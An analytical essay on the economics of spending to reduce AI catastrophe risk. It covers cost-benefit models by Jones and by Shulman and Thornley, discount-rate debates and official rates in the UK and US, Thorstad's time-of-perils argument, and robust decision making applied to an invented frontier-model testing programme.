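Without any spending the risk is δ₀, and φ is the fraction of it that money can remove at all. The number a sets how fast it does so. In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent and half of it is removable. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half, which takes the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. Jones finds that the best amount to spend is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, and varies one input at a time:

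| Change to the baseline | Best yearly spending, % of GDP | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
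| Catastrophe comes after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Spending on AI safety should fall if money does little to reduce the risk, and also if it reduces the risk so effectively that less is needed. The best amount falls to zero if a year's GDP would remove only 10 percent of the removable risk, if only a tenth of the risk is removable, or if the initial risk is 0.1 percent.

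Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random, including an initial risk anywhere from 0 to 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the runs and zero in 33.1 percent, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. When the initial risk could be as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent. Jones did not count future generations in any of these runs.

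### Why the shares look too high

These results are hard to reconcile with their starting assumption that a life is worth $10 million. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 a person under that assumption. Even removing the whole risk would be worth only $100,000 a person, less than the spending costs.

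The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures income and spending in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years, as 180 years of consumption instead of 18 ten-year periods. This makes survival look ten times too valuable relative to spending. With consistent units and the rest of the baseline unchanged, the first dollar spent on safety buys only about 42 cents' worth of survival, so the best amount to spend is zero. Spending would still be worthwhile only in the last row of the table.

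This doesn't sink the case for spending, because a 1 percent risk is low by the standards of the surveys. With consistent units and the same effectiveness, spending starts to pay once the initial risk is above about 2.4 percent. At 5 percent, a median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the best amount is about 8 percent of GDP a year. (The survey question had no ten-year limit, so the match is loose.)

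The headline claim, that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified, can also be tested without the model. Over ten years, that would cost $8,500 a person. At $10 million a life, the spending is justified if it lowers everyone's risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points, which is about a twelfth of a 1 percent risk or a sixtieth of a 5 percent risk. Under the baseline curve, it would lower the risk by only 0.034 points. But the curve depends on a guess about how much spending a whole year's GDP would reduce the risk, which is a poor guide to the effect of the first few billion dollars. Early spending could easily work much better than the curve implies, or be wasted.

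In slides from August 2025, Jones called it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, or about $100 billion a year, which is a much safer claim than the 15.8 percent figure. One year of that spending costs less than $300 a person and breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.003 percentage points.

A result from information security gives a rough ceiling on safety spending. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002, under fairly broad assumptions, that the best amount to spend on protection never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss. For a 1 percent risk of death, the ceiling is $37,000 a person, or a little over 4 percent of GDP a year for ten years.

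The paper dates from March 2025. Jones has since gone on leave to join The Anthropic Institute, a research arm of the AI developer, according to *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*, a notice from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR.

### The case for a smaller package

Shulman and Thornley argue from much smaller sums. They start from published estimates, mostly by the philosopher Toby Ord, of the risks over the next century: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. They count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least 5 billion people. The combined risk is about 17 percent a century, or 1.85 percent a decade if spread evenly. On these figures, an American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car crash.

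One cost-benefit analysis prices a package of measures for the US government that includes vaccine prototypes, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. The package would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and the analysis assumes it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the package would save, on average, about 180,000 of 330 million Americans. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the official range, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting this by 7 percent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost.

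Those inputs are deliberately cautious. With a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley think more realistic, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefits are over twenty times the cost. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive.

The 0.1-point figure is an assumption. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and saying that the package would surely prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That may well be right for the whole package, but AI accounts for at most $10 billion of it. Most of the money is for pandemics, where the argument has firmer support because it doesn't require forecasting anything unprecedented. Pandemics as bad as Covid-19 come about once a century, and by one estimate, Covid-19 cost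 the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth $32 billion a year.

No such record exists for AI. But the AI part costs so little that even a small reduction in risk would justify it. Under the same cautious values, $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by 1 in 65,000.

Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism, the view that we should be particularly concerned with how humanity's long-term future goes. Many longtermists think extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley don't want governments to base policy on this premise, because it would justify almost any sacrifice today for a minuscule reduction in extinction risk. A government might pay researchers large salaries to stop working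 on risky technologies, or cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies. Voters wouldn't tolerate this for long, and Shulman and Thornley think longtermists also have moral reasons to respect their fellow citizens' preferences.

They also think that following ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk of extinction by nearly as much. The best measures already pass that test, and each one leaves less risk for the next to remove. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10 percent chance of escaping, and an escape has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, so the overall risk is 1 percent. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point. Halving the other afterwards removes only a quarter of a point.

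Longtermists can still persuade people to pay voluntarily for the distant future. If Americans were each willing to give $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors could restart civilization. The claim that little else would be lost by following cost-benefit analysis instead of longtermism seems weaker for AI than for pandemics. If research and testing were not enough and only a very long pause in AI development would work, the two approaches could recommend quite different policies.

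### How much risk is growth worth?

The calculations so far leave out how AI might benefit people. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023; published in a journal in 2024) asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. An average American currently values a year of life at about six years of consumption, so the risk from another year of AI is equivalent to losing about 6 percent of consumption. That is less than the 10 percent gain, so another year of AI is worth the risk.

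As people get richer, however, a year of life becomes worth more to them relative to extra consumption. They should stop when it is worth ten years of consumption. When that happens depends on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of income adds the same satisfaction, and people should continue for forty years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4 percent chance. If the risk of extinction is 2 percent a year instead of 1, even people with a risk aversion of 1 should stop immediately, because the yearly cost of 12 percent exceeds the gain.

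A second version has a single risk at the moment when people adopt advanced AI. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, does a similar calculation with growth of 30 percent a year and a discount rate of 3 percent. The table gives the largest chance of extinction worth accepting:

| Risk aversion | Jones, 10% growth | Jones, 10% growth and half the death rate | *The Economics of p(doom)*, 30% growth |
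|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 45% |
| 1.5 | not given | not given | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | not given |

When risk aversion is above 1, there is a limit to how much satisfaction people can get from consumption, however rich they become. At a risk aversion of 3, even infinite consumption isn't worth more than a 2.6 percent chance of extinction. Extra consumption is worth more to the poor, so they should accept more risk than the rich. Longer lives can justify a larger risk, because someone whom AI saves from cancer gains years of life, which are also what an AI catastrophe would take away. Jones finds that if AI halved the death rate, even quite cautious people would accept a chance of extinction of more than one in four.

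At a risk aversion of 2, the two papers' figures for acceptable risk differ by a factor of several thousand because their models value life so differently. Faster growth can't explain the gap, since it should make more risk acceptable. Jones sets the value of a year of life at six years of consumption, to match official figures. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the level needed to survive. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level, which makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption at a risk aversion of 1.5, and far more at 2. Anyone who accepts the official value of a life should therefore prefer Jones's figures and treat 0.28 percent as much too strict.

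*The Economics of p(doom)* also estimates what people would pay to remove the risk. At a risk aversion of 1, they should give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. The figure is less absurd than it sounds because, with 30 percent growth, consumption would be back at its old level in about seven years. It mostly reflects the future wealth projected in the model.

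These papers make some large assumptions. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like this assumes a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals differ from ours) will harm people, without asking what incentives it would have to help or harm them. Jones points out that the calculation leaves out the option to delay, which may be best until safety research has lowered the risk. He also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and many people would disagree.

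### Very large losses

The value of a statistical life is estimated from small changes in risk, often around 1 in 10,000. A 1 percent risk is 100 times larger than that. At a 10 percent risk, the figure implies that an average person would pay $1 million to eliminate the risk, and few people have that much. The figure is therefore probably too high for the largest risks, at least as a measure of what people could pay.

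If each death is valued at $10 million, the deaths of all 330 million Americans would be a loss of $3.3 quadrillion. Because that loss is finite, a small enough probability makes the expected loss negligible. In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman proved that the expected loss can be infinite when losses have no such limit, a result he called the dismal theorem.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, a 0.1 percent chance that it falls to a hundredth, a 0.01 percent chance that it falls to a thousandth, and so on. At a risk aversion of 2, an extra dollar in those futures is worth 100, 10,000 and 1 million times as much as a dollar today. Multiplying these values by their probabilities gives 1, 10 and 100. Each worse future adds more than the last, so the expected value of a dollar saved for the future is infinite,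 and people should give up nearly everything now to have slightly more then. If each future were instead a thousand times less likely than the one before, the terms would be 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and the sum would be finite. Weitzman argued that when there is little data about an unprecedented change, we can't rule out probabilities that shrink as slowly as in the first example.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. Very bad outcomes must be likely enough, and the value of an extra dollar must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. People with such preferences would pay any amount to remove the tiniest chance of ruin, but real people and governments don't. Nordhaus seems right that the infinite answer should not guide policy. But Weitzman had himself suggested limiting the loss, and he worried that the answer would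 then depend heavily on the limit the analyst chose. The models of AI support his concern about sensitivity to assumptions. Counting one future generation nearly doubled the recommended spending in the first model, and a different value of life changed the acceptable risk from 4.9 to 0.001 percent.

### Estimating losses as terrorism insurers do

Analysts may not even know which AI catastrophes to put a price on. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues think this is the main weakness of current risk analysis (*Dark Speculation*, 2025). People tend to expect only the kinds of disaster that have already happened, so analysts have too short a list of events to assign probabilities to.

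Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggest copying something the US government already does for terrorism. Under a federal programme set up after the September 11 attacks, insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover, and the government pays most of the losses above a certain threshold. Once a year the Treasury also describes an imaginary attack and asks each insurer to work out its own losses and how much the government would have to pay. An outside firm then combines the answers. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia while malware shuts down a large cloud provider. The Treasury gives the coordinates of the crash and tells insurers to assume that cloud service returns within 168 hours.

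All but the smallest insurers have had to take part in the programme since 2017, and at least 90 percent respond. In one earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion. The programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year. An AI version would use scenarios such as an AI-assisted bioweapon or cyberattack, and Carpenter and colleagues expect that writing them would also suggest precautions people could take now.

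They acknowledge that an AI catastrophe might be far larger than a terrorist attack, perhaps global, with one disaster setting off others. They respond that a pandemic or a cyberattack does much the same damage whether or not AI was involved, so insurers already know how to estimate part of the damage. They add that in the autumn of 2001 people thought terrorism was uninsurable too, but the market for terrorism insurance is now thriving.

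At this price the proposal is easy to support, and it would replace some guesses about losses with professional estimates. But insurers in the terrorism exercise estimate only what an attack would cost if it happened. They aren't asked how likely an attack is or how much a given precaution would reduce the danger, and those two estimates made the most difference to the results of the calculations above. The exercise would also be most useful for disasters that insurers and their customers would survive.

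## How much should costs and benefits decades away count today?

Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years roughly halved the benefits of Shulman and Thornley's catastrophe package. Over longer periods, the discount can matter more than the size of the danger. Economists convert a future amount into its present value, the sum today that they treat as equally important:

PV = X / (1 + r)^t

Analysts reduce future costs and benefits by a yearly percentage called the discount rate. A loss of 100 in 30 years counts as 55 today at a rate of 2 percent, 41 at 3 percent and 13 at 7 percent. Governments usually state these rates after removing inflation, so the reduction does not reflect rising prices.

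The invented table of three safety measures did not discount later costs. Suppose each measure is paid for today and all later costs come in 30 years. With the worried expert's probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for low, medium and high danger, the expected later cost is 19 under minimal measures and 5.2 under the standing programme. The programme costs 6 today and saves 13.8 in 30 years. At a discount rate of 2 percent, that saving is worth 7.6 today, so the programme has the lowest expected cost. At 3 percent, it is worth only 5.7, and minimal measures are cheaper. The two options cost the same at a discount rate r of about 2.8 percent, where 13.8 / (1 + r)^30 equals 6.

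Rules that use no probabilities still compare totals that mix present and later costs, so they depend on the rate too:

| Rule | No discounting | 2% | 3% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | Programme | Programme | Minimal measures | Minimal measures |
| Worst-case rule | Restriction | Programme | Programme | Programme |
| Minimax regret | Programme | Programme | Programme | Minimal measures |

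At a discount rate of 7 percent, the total cost if the danger is high is 13.1 under minimal measures and 10.5 under the programme. The largest regret is therefore 2.7 for minimal measures, compared with 6 for the programme, which is the amount wasted if the danger is low. Minimax regret favours minimal measures once the rate rises above about 5.8 percent. The worst-case rule stops favouring the restriction at a much lower rate, about 1.4 percent, because nearly all of the restriction's cost falls today.

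These results depend on the later costs arriving in 30 years. If they arrived in three, minimal measures would have the lowest expected cost only at discount rates above 32 percent. People who expect the critical events in 2027 can therefore mostly ignore the debate over discount rates, at least for losses that follow soon after.

### The Ramsey formula

Many economists start from a formula that goes back to the mathematician Frank Ramsey in 1928:

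r = δ + μg

The first term, δ, is pure time preference, the rate at which people's welfare counts for less simply because it comes later. The variable g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and μ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. In Jones's models, μ also measures risk aversion.

If μ is 1, someone twice as rich benefits half as much from an extra dollar, and if μ is 2, a quarter as much. When consumption grows by 2 percent a year for 30 years, people become 1.81 times as rich. With μ at 1, an extra dollar then does 55 percent as much good as it does today, which is equivalent to a discount rate of 2 percent a year. So μg accounts for the likelihood that our descendants will need the money less than we do, and any δ above zero discounts their benefits further.

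The United Kingdom has used a version of this formula since 2003. It set δ at 0.5 percent, μ at 1 and g at 2 percent, then added 1 percent for catastrophic risk, for a discount rate of 3.5 percent. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, a report commissioned by the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend changing most of these numbers. They lower g, which was the average growth rate for 1949 to 1999, to 1.5 percent, raise μ to 1.25 and leave δ unchanged. They also subtract half a percentage point for rare disasters, because the chance of a severe slump gives people a reason to save. The result is 1.875 percent, which they round up to 2 percent after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and other countries' practice.

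They add 1 percent to this for risk, which brings the rate for ordinary projects to 3 percent. They do so because most public projects pay off best when the economy is doing well, and extra money is worth less in good times than in bad. A railway, for example, pays off best when more people are travelling to work.

### Stern against Nordhaus

The best-known dispute over the formula's inputs followed the economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change for the British government. Stern used a δ of 0.1 percent, a μ of 1 and growth of 1.3 percent, which gave a rate of 1.4 percent. William Nordhaus used a δ of 1.5 percent, a μ of 2 and growth of about 2 percent, which gave a rate of about 5.5 percent. A loss of 100 in a century counts as 25 today at Stern's rate and about 0.5 at Nordhaus's. Stern recommended large and immediate cuts in emissions, while Nordhaus favoured modest cuts that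 became stricter over time. When Nordhaus put Stern's δ and μ into his own climate model, the model's optimal carbon price rose roughly tenfold.

Stern argued on ethical grounds that a person's date of birth is no better a reason to count their suffering for less than their place of birth. Ramsey himself had called discounting by date of birth indefensible. Nordhaus thought the rate should match the returns people earn on their investments. If a society can earn 5.5 percent elsewhere, a climate measure that returns 1.4 percent leaves future people poorer than they could have been.

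Nordhaus also applied Stern's inputs to a hypothetical flaw in the climate that would cost 0.1 percent of consumption every year, starting in 2200 and lasting forever. Those inputs would justify giving up as much as 56 percent of a year's consumption today to repair it. If δ is 1.5 percent and μ stays at 1, the figure drops to less than half of 1 percent.

The same choice came up again in the British review of 2026. The research centre CETEx, in its *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book* (2026), recommended that the Treasury keep basing its rate on society's preferences rather than on the returns available to private investors. Freeman and Groom took much the same view. They note that some approaches to welfare set δ at zero, but they kept δ at 0.5 percent based on expert opinion and the best available evidence. They admit that good estimates of society's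 preferences are scarce.

Nordhaus's argument from investment returns is strongest for AI harms that money can make up for. If AI-assisted cyberattacks will cost banks $10 billion in 2056, a fund that grows at the market rate could pay for the damage. The fund could not compensate people who had died, or anyone at all after human extinction.

### Faster growth from AI

If AI makes economies grow much faster, the Ramsey formula gives a much higher discount rate. With δ at 0.5 percent and μ at 1.25, growth of 1.5 percent a year implies a rate of about 2.4 percent, before any adjustment for disasters. Growth of 10 percent, which Jones considered in *The A.I. Dilemma*, implies 13 percent. A loss of 100 in 30 years then counts as less than 3 today, instead of 49 at the lower rate, because people would be 17 times as rich and losing $1,000 would hardly matter to them.

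This reasoning assumes that the people who suffer the loss will be richer than people today, but they won't be if an AI catastrophe ends growth. If consumption in 30 years is no higher than it is today, the growth term disappears, leaving only δ, and a further loss of 100 counts as 86. If the catastrophe has halved consumption, each extra dollar is worth 2.4 times as much as today, and the loss counts as about 205. An analyst who applies a single rate based on average growth to every future will therefore undervalue the measures that help most in the worst futures.

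Deaths need a different correction because richer people also pay more to avoid dying. If the dollar value of a life grows as fast as income and μ is 1, this growth cancels the growth term in the discount rate, again leaving only δ. Freeman and Groom want the British government to treat health this way, converting it into money at a value that rises over time and then discounting it like everything else.

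Bond yields are an imperfect test of these growth forecasts. Freeman and Groom report that 30-year British government bonds yielded 2.2 percent above inflation in June 2026, far below 13 percent. Investors evidently did not expect explosive growth, though they may have been wrong. A high yield would be harder to interpret. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out in 2023 that people who expect extinction, like those who expect rapid growth, have less reason to save, which pushes interest rates up. A government that took its discount rate from the market could therefore spend less on safety because investors had become more afraid of extinction.

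### Why an uncertain rate falls over time

Martin Weitzman showed in 1998 that not knowing the right rate is itself a reason to use a lower one for the distant future. Suppose that the right rate is either 1 percent or 7 percent, with equal probability, and will stay the same forever. The average is 4 percent, and at that rate a loss of 100 in a century counts as 2. But the present value is what matters for the decision, so Weitzman averaged the present values instead. At 1 percent the loss counts as 37, and at 7 percent as 0.1, for an average of about 18.5. The single rate that gives the same answer is the effective rate, R:

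(1 + R(t))^(−t) = ½ × 1.01^(−t) + ½ × 1.07^(−t)

| Years ahead | Value of 100 at 1% | Value of 100 at 7% | Average | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0 | 93.5 | 96.2 | 3.9% |
| 30 | 74.2 | 13.1 | 43.7 | 2.8% |
| 100 | 37.0 | 0.1 | 18.5 | 1.7% |

The effective rate falls because the 7 percent case soon contributes almost nothing to the average. After a few centuries, nearly all of the value comes from the 1 percent case, so the effective rate approaches 1 percent. In the invented table, the effective rate at 30 years is so close to the switching point that the programme and minimal measures cost almost the same. An official who used the average rate of 4 percent would readily have chosen minimal measures.

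Christian Gollier, another economist, found a problem in 2004. Averaging what a dollar invested today will be worth in the future, instead of what a future dollar is worth today, makes the effective rate rise with time. After a century, the invested dollar will be worth $2.70 at 1 percent and $868 at 7 percent. The average is about $435, which is what a steady 6.3 percent would produce. Gollier and Weitzman resolved the problem together in 2010 by showing that both averages leave out how much people would need the money in each case. Once the calculation includes that, the rate falls with time as long as the uncertainty is lasting.

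That condition matters because if a fresh coin toss chose between 1 and 7 percent every year, the good and bad years would largely cancel, and the effective rate would stay at 3.9 percent forever. Freeman and Groom looked for lasting swings in British consumption between 1830 and 2025 and found too little to produce much of a decline in the rate. They still recommend a falling rate, because nobody knows whether the economy will enter a long period of slower growth, but the rate they recommend falls by only three-quarters of a percentage point over a century. They also warn that at very long horizons, schedules of falling rates are extremely sensitive to small changes in the assumptions.

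Discount rates that are lower for more distant years can also lead a government to reverse its own decisions. If it used 2.25 percent for distant years and 3 percent for near ones, it would approve a plan to spend 100 in year 80 and get back 102.6 in year 81. When year 80 arrived, it would cancel the plan because the 2.6 percent return would be below the 3 percent rate for near years. The reversal is justified if people have learned in the meantime which rate was right, but a schedule that restarts each year produces it even when they have learned nothing.

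Weitzman's method suits disagreements about facts, such as future growth, better than disagreements about ethics. In 2001 he applied it to the answers of more than 2,000 economists, whose preferred discount rates averaged about 4 percent. Some of them presumably chose different rates because they cared more or less about future generations, and no later evidence will show which of them was right.

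### Official rates in the United States and the United Kingdom

US agencies that write regulations follow Circular A-4, a guide from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The 2003 version calls for two discount rates, 3 percent and 7 percent. According to a comment by the American Action Forum, a think tank, the 3 percent rate reflects how people trade off the present against the future, and the 7 percent rate reflects the average pre-tax return on private capital.

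In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced the 3 and 7 percent rates with a default of 2 percent, up from 1.7 percent in its draft (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). The new circular also set lower rates for effects in the distant future. One of the nine peer reviewers later wrote in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* that most of them had thought the discount rate changes ill-advised. In January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the new version and reinstate the previous one, which brought back the old rates. OMB also publishes yearly rates under Circular A-94, but these do not apply to regulatory analysis (OMB, 2026).

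The British equivalent is HM Treasury's *The Green Book*, which covers regulations as well as public spending. The University of York (2026) reported that the Chancellor had confirmed in the autumn Budget that the book's main discount rate would fall from 3.5 to 3 percent. The Treasury updated the book on 28 October 2026. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. Freeman and Groom recommended a rate of 2.5 percent for years 31 to 75 and 2.25 percent from then up to year 125. Beyond that, they would drop the discount rate and estimate people's welfare directly.

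They also recommended a much lower rate, starting at 1.5 percent, for what they call social insurance, meaning projects that bring most of their benefits when society is in serious trouble. Their examples are pandemic preparedness and defences against the largest terrorist attacks. They don't mention AI, but measures against an AI catastrophe seem to fit the description just as well. A department would need the Treasury's consent to use the lower rate.

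The last column below gives the measure with the lowest expected cost in the invented table, using the worried expert's probabilities.

| Rate | 100 in 30 years | 100 in 100 years | Cheapest measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2003 circular, lower rate: 3% | 41 | 5.2 | Minimal measures |
| US, 2003 circular, higher rate: 7% | 13 | 0.1 | Minimal measures |
| US, 2023 circular, revoked: default of 2%, without its lower long-run rates | 55 | 14 | Programme |
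| UK until October 2026: 3.5%, falling to 2.5% | 36 | 5.1 | Minimal measures |
| UK main rate of 3%, falling as the review recommends | 41 | 7.8 | Minimal measures |
| UK review's social insurance rate: 1.5%, falling to 0.75% | 64 | 34 | Programme |

So a change of administration in Washington, or a British official's view of what counts as insurance, could decide whether the programme goes ahead, even if nobody's estimate of the danger changed. Freeman and Groom nevertheless advise departments not to test their results at other discount rates, arguing that a present value should reflect the Treasury's single best judgement. That may be sensible for a road bypass, but ministers ought to know when the case for a safety measure depends on whether the rate is above or below 2.8 percent.

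### Extinction risk and the discount rate

Even people who reject pure time preference usually accept discounting future welfare for the chance that the beneficiaries will never exist. If the risk of extinction is h a year, a benefit t years away has a (1 − h)^t chance of reaching anyone, so accounting for this risk is almost the same as adding h to the discount rate. Stern's rate of 0.1 percent a year accounted for this risk alone, and implies a nearly 10 percent chance of extinction per century. Samotsvety's 25 percent chance of AI takeover by 2100 would add nearly 0.4 percentage points to the annual rate if every takeover killed everyone.

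The 1 percent for catastrophic risk in the old British formula covered extinction, individual deaths and projects becoming obsolete. Freeman and Groom note that nobody had specified how much was for each. If all of it had been for extinction, the British government would have been assuming a 63 percent chance that humanity dies out within a century. Freeman and Groom keep the 1 percent, but only as the allowance for ordinary economic risk.

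Analysts can easily count the risk of an AI catastrophe twice. The high-danger column of the invented table already includes it. If they also add the chance of that catastrophe to the discount rate, a greater danger becomes a reason to spend less on preventing it. The rate should include only dangers that the measure doesn't affect, such as nuclear war.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils*, draws a surprising conclusion from those remaining dangers. In the simplest version of Thorstad's model, every century is worth v if humanity survives it, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, h. The expected value of the future is then

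V = v(1 − h) + v(1 − h)² + ... = v(1 − h) / h

At a constant risk of 20 percent a century, the expected value of the whole future is only four times the value of one century. Suppose a measure removes a fraction f of this century's risk, h, and leaves later risks unchanged. It raises the chance of surviving this century by fh. Survival is worth the value of this century, v, plus the expected value of everything after it, which comes to v/h. The measure is therefore worth fh × v/h = fv. Because h cancels out, halving this century's risk is worth half a century's value whether the risk is 20 percent or 1 percent a century.

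A measure that removes a fixed amount of risk is worth less the higher the continuing risk is. Taking one percentage point off this century's risk is worth one century if the continuing risk is 1 percent per century, but only a twentieth of a century if it is 20 percent, because something else will probably kill everyone fairly soon. Many people who want to spend heavily on preventing extinction believe both that the risk is high and that the future is enormously valuable, but Thorstad argues that these beliefs are in tension.

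In the model, all centuries are equally good. If instead the second is twice as good as the first, the third three times as good, and so on, removing all of this century's risk is worth v/h. When h is 20 percent, that is five times the first century's value, which is more than before but far from astronomical.

Defenders of such spending can reply that the risk won't stay high. Toby Ord, whose risk estimates Shulman and Thornley use, argues that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period because its power has outgrown its wisdom. Suppose the risk is 20 percent this century and then drops permanently to 0.1 percent. Removing one percentage point of risk now is worth ten centuries, 200 times as much as if the risk stayed at 20 percent. But this reply depends on the drop coming soon. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, removing that point is worth about 1.4 centuries,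 and if it lasts twenty, about a fifth of a century.

Thorstad doubts that there is good evidence for such a large, quick fall in risk. AI may be the best candidate for one, since the AI Futures Project describes a single takeoff lasting a year or two, after which trustworthy AI might help guard against all other risks. But each new generation of AI systems may bring its own danger, in which case a lasting reduction in risk is worth far more than a temporary one. If the risk stays at 20 percent per century, halving it in every century is worth five centuries, ten times as much as halving it in this century alone.

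Thorstad's argument is much weaker for anyone who counts only people already alive, as Jones does in the main version of the spending model. A continuing risk of 20 percent a century reduces the expected value of 40 more years of life by about 4 percent, so the case for protecting those years is almost as strong as it would be without that risk.

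## How can a measure be tested against thousands of futures?

Thorstad's conclusion depends on how soon the risk falls, and other results have depended just as heavily on the discount rate or on how much a dollar of research reduces the risk. Jones handled uncertain inputs by averaging millions of random runs, but the average helps only people who accept the probabilities assigned to those inputs. Analysts can also keep the runs separate, pick out those in which a measure does badly, and look for what they have in common. Robust decision making (RDM), which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1990s and early 2000s, is based on this idea.

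RDM grew out of an argument about war games. In April 1982, Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands and Britain sent a fleet. RAND analysts who distrusted their colleagues' computer models of combat challenged those colleagues to predict the outcome. The colleagues declined, saying the models were for insight, not prediction. A decade later Steven Bankes, also at RAND, named this kind of use exploratory modeling, which means working out what follows from many different sets of assumptions without treating any of them as the truth. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) still describes RDM as a way to get better decisions rather than better predictions.

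### The steps of robust decision making

Analysts and decision-makers first list the uncertain inputs, the available measures, the relations that connect these to outcomes, and the criteria for judging the outcomes. The relations are usually expressed as a computer model. The analysts then test every measure in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with its own values for the inputs. Next they search the results for the conditions under which a measure fails, a step called scenario discovery. Finally, they redesign the measure to deal with those conditions and run all the tests again.

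Nobody has to agree on probabilities before the analysis starts. Analysts use them only at the end, if at all, to tell an official how likely the failure conditions would have to be for another measure to be the better choice.

In an early example from 2000, Robalino and Lempert examined whether governments should rely on carbon taxes alone or also subsidize clean technology. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs. They chose 1,611 futures that differed from one another as much as possible but still reproduced the previous fifty years of economic growth and energy use. Emissions in the middle of this century still varied across these futures by up to a factor of ten. Taxes alone did best where new technology spread easily or climate change did little damage, and taxes plus subsidies did best in the other futures. Taxes alone won only by small margins, whereas the combination's advantage could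 be large. They then had a computer search for futures that would contradict this result, and it found none after running for most of the time they spent writing the paper.

### A testing programme in 1,000 futures

An invented example shows how the same steps would work for an AI safety measure. A programme tests new frontier models before release and makes developers fix the dangerous flaws it finds. Three inputs are uncertain: the share of dangerous flaws the tests catch (10 to 100 percent), the time between new models (one to ten months), and the harm the flaws would do without any testing ($10 billion to $100 billion). Combining ten evenly spaced values for each input gives 1,000 futures.

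A full set of tests takes four months, so if a new model arrives every two months, the testers get through only half of them. The loss that remains is

loss = harm × (1 − share of flaws caught × share of models tested)

Here, the programme fails if the remaining loss is above 40. Suppose the harm would be 80 without the programme, the tests catch 60 percent of flaws and a new model arrives every two months. The programme then removes 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 percent, of the harm, leaving a loss of 56, so it fails. If new models arrived every four months instead, the loss would be 32.

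Over the whole set, the programme fails in 288 futures. Without it, the loss would be above 40 in 600 futures. To find out what the 288 failures have in common, analysts often use the patient rule induction method, which the statisticians Friedman and Fisher described in 1999. It starts with a box that contains all the futures, 29 percent of which are failures here. It then tests cutting a thin slice off each side of the box, such as the futures with the least harm or those with the best tests. It makes the cut that most raises the share of failures in the box, then repeats the process on what remains. The method is called "patient" because each slice is thin, so one early cut can't remove much that matters.

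In the example, the first four cuts remove the futures with harm of 40 or less, where the programme cannot fail. Six more cuts leave a box of 250 futures in which the harm is at least 60 and the tests catch at most half the flaws. The programme fails in 221 of these futures.

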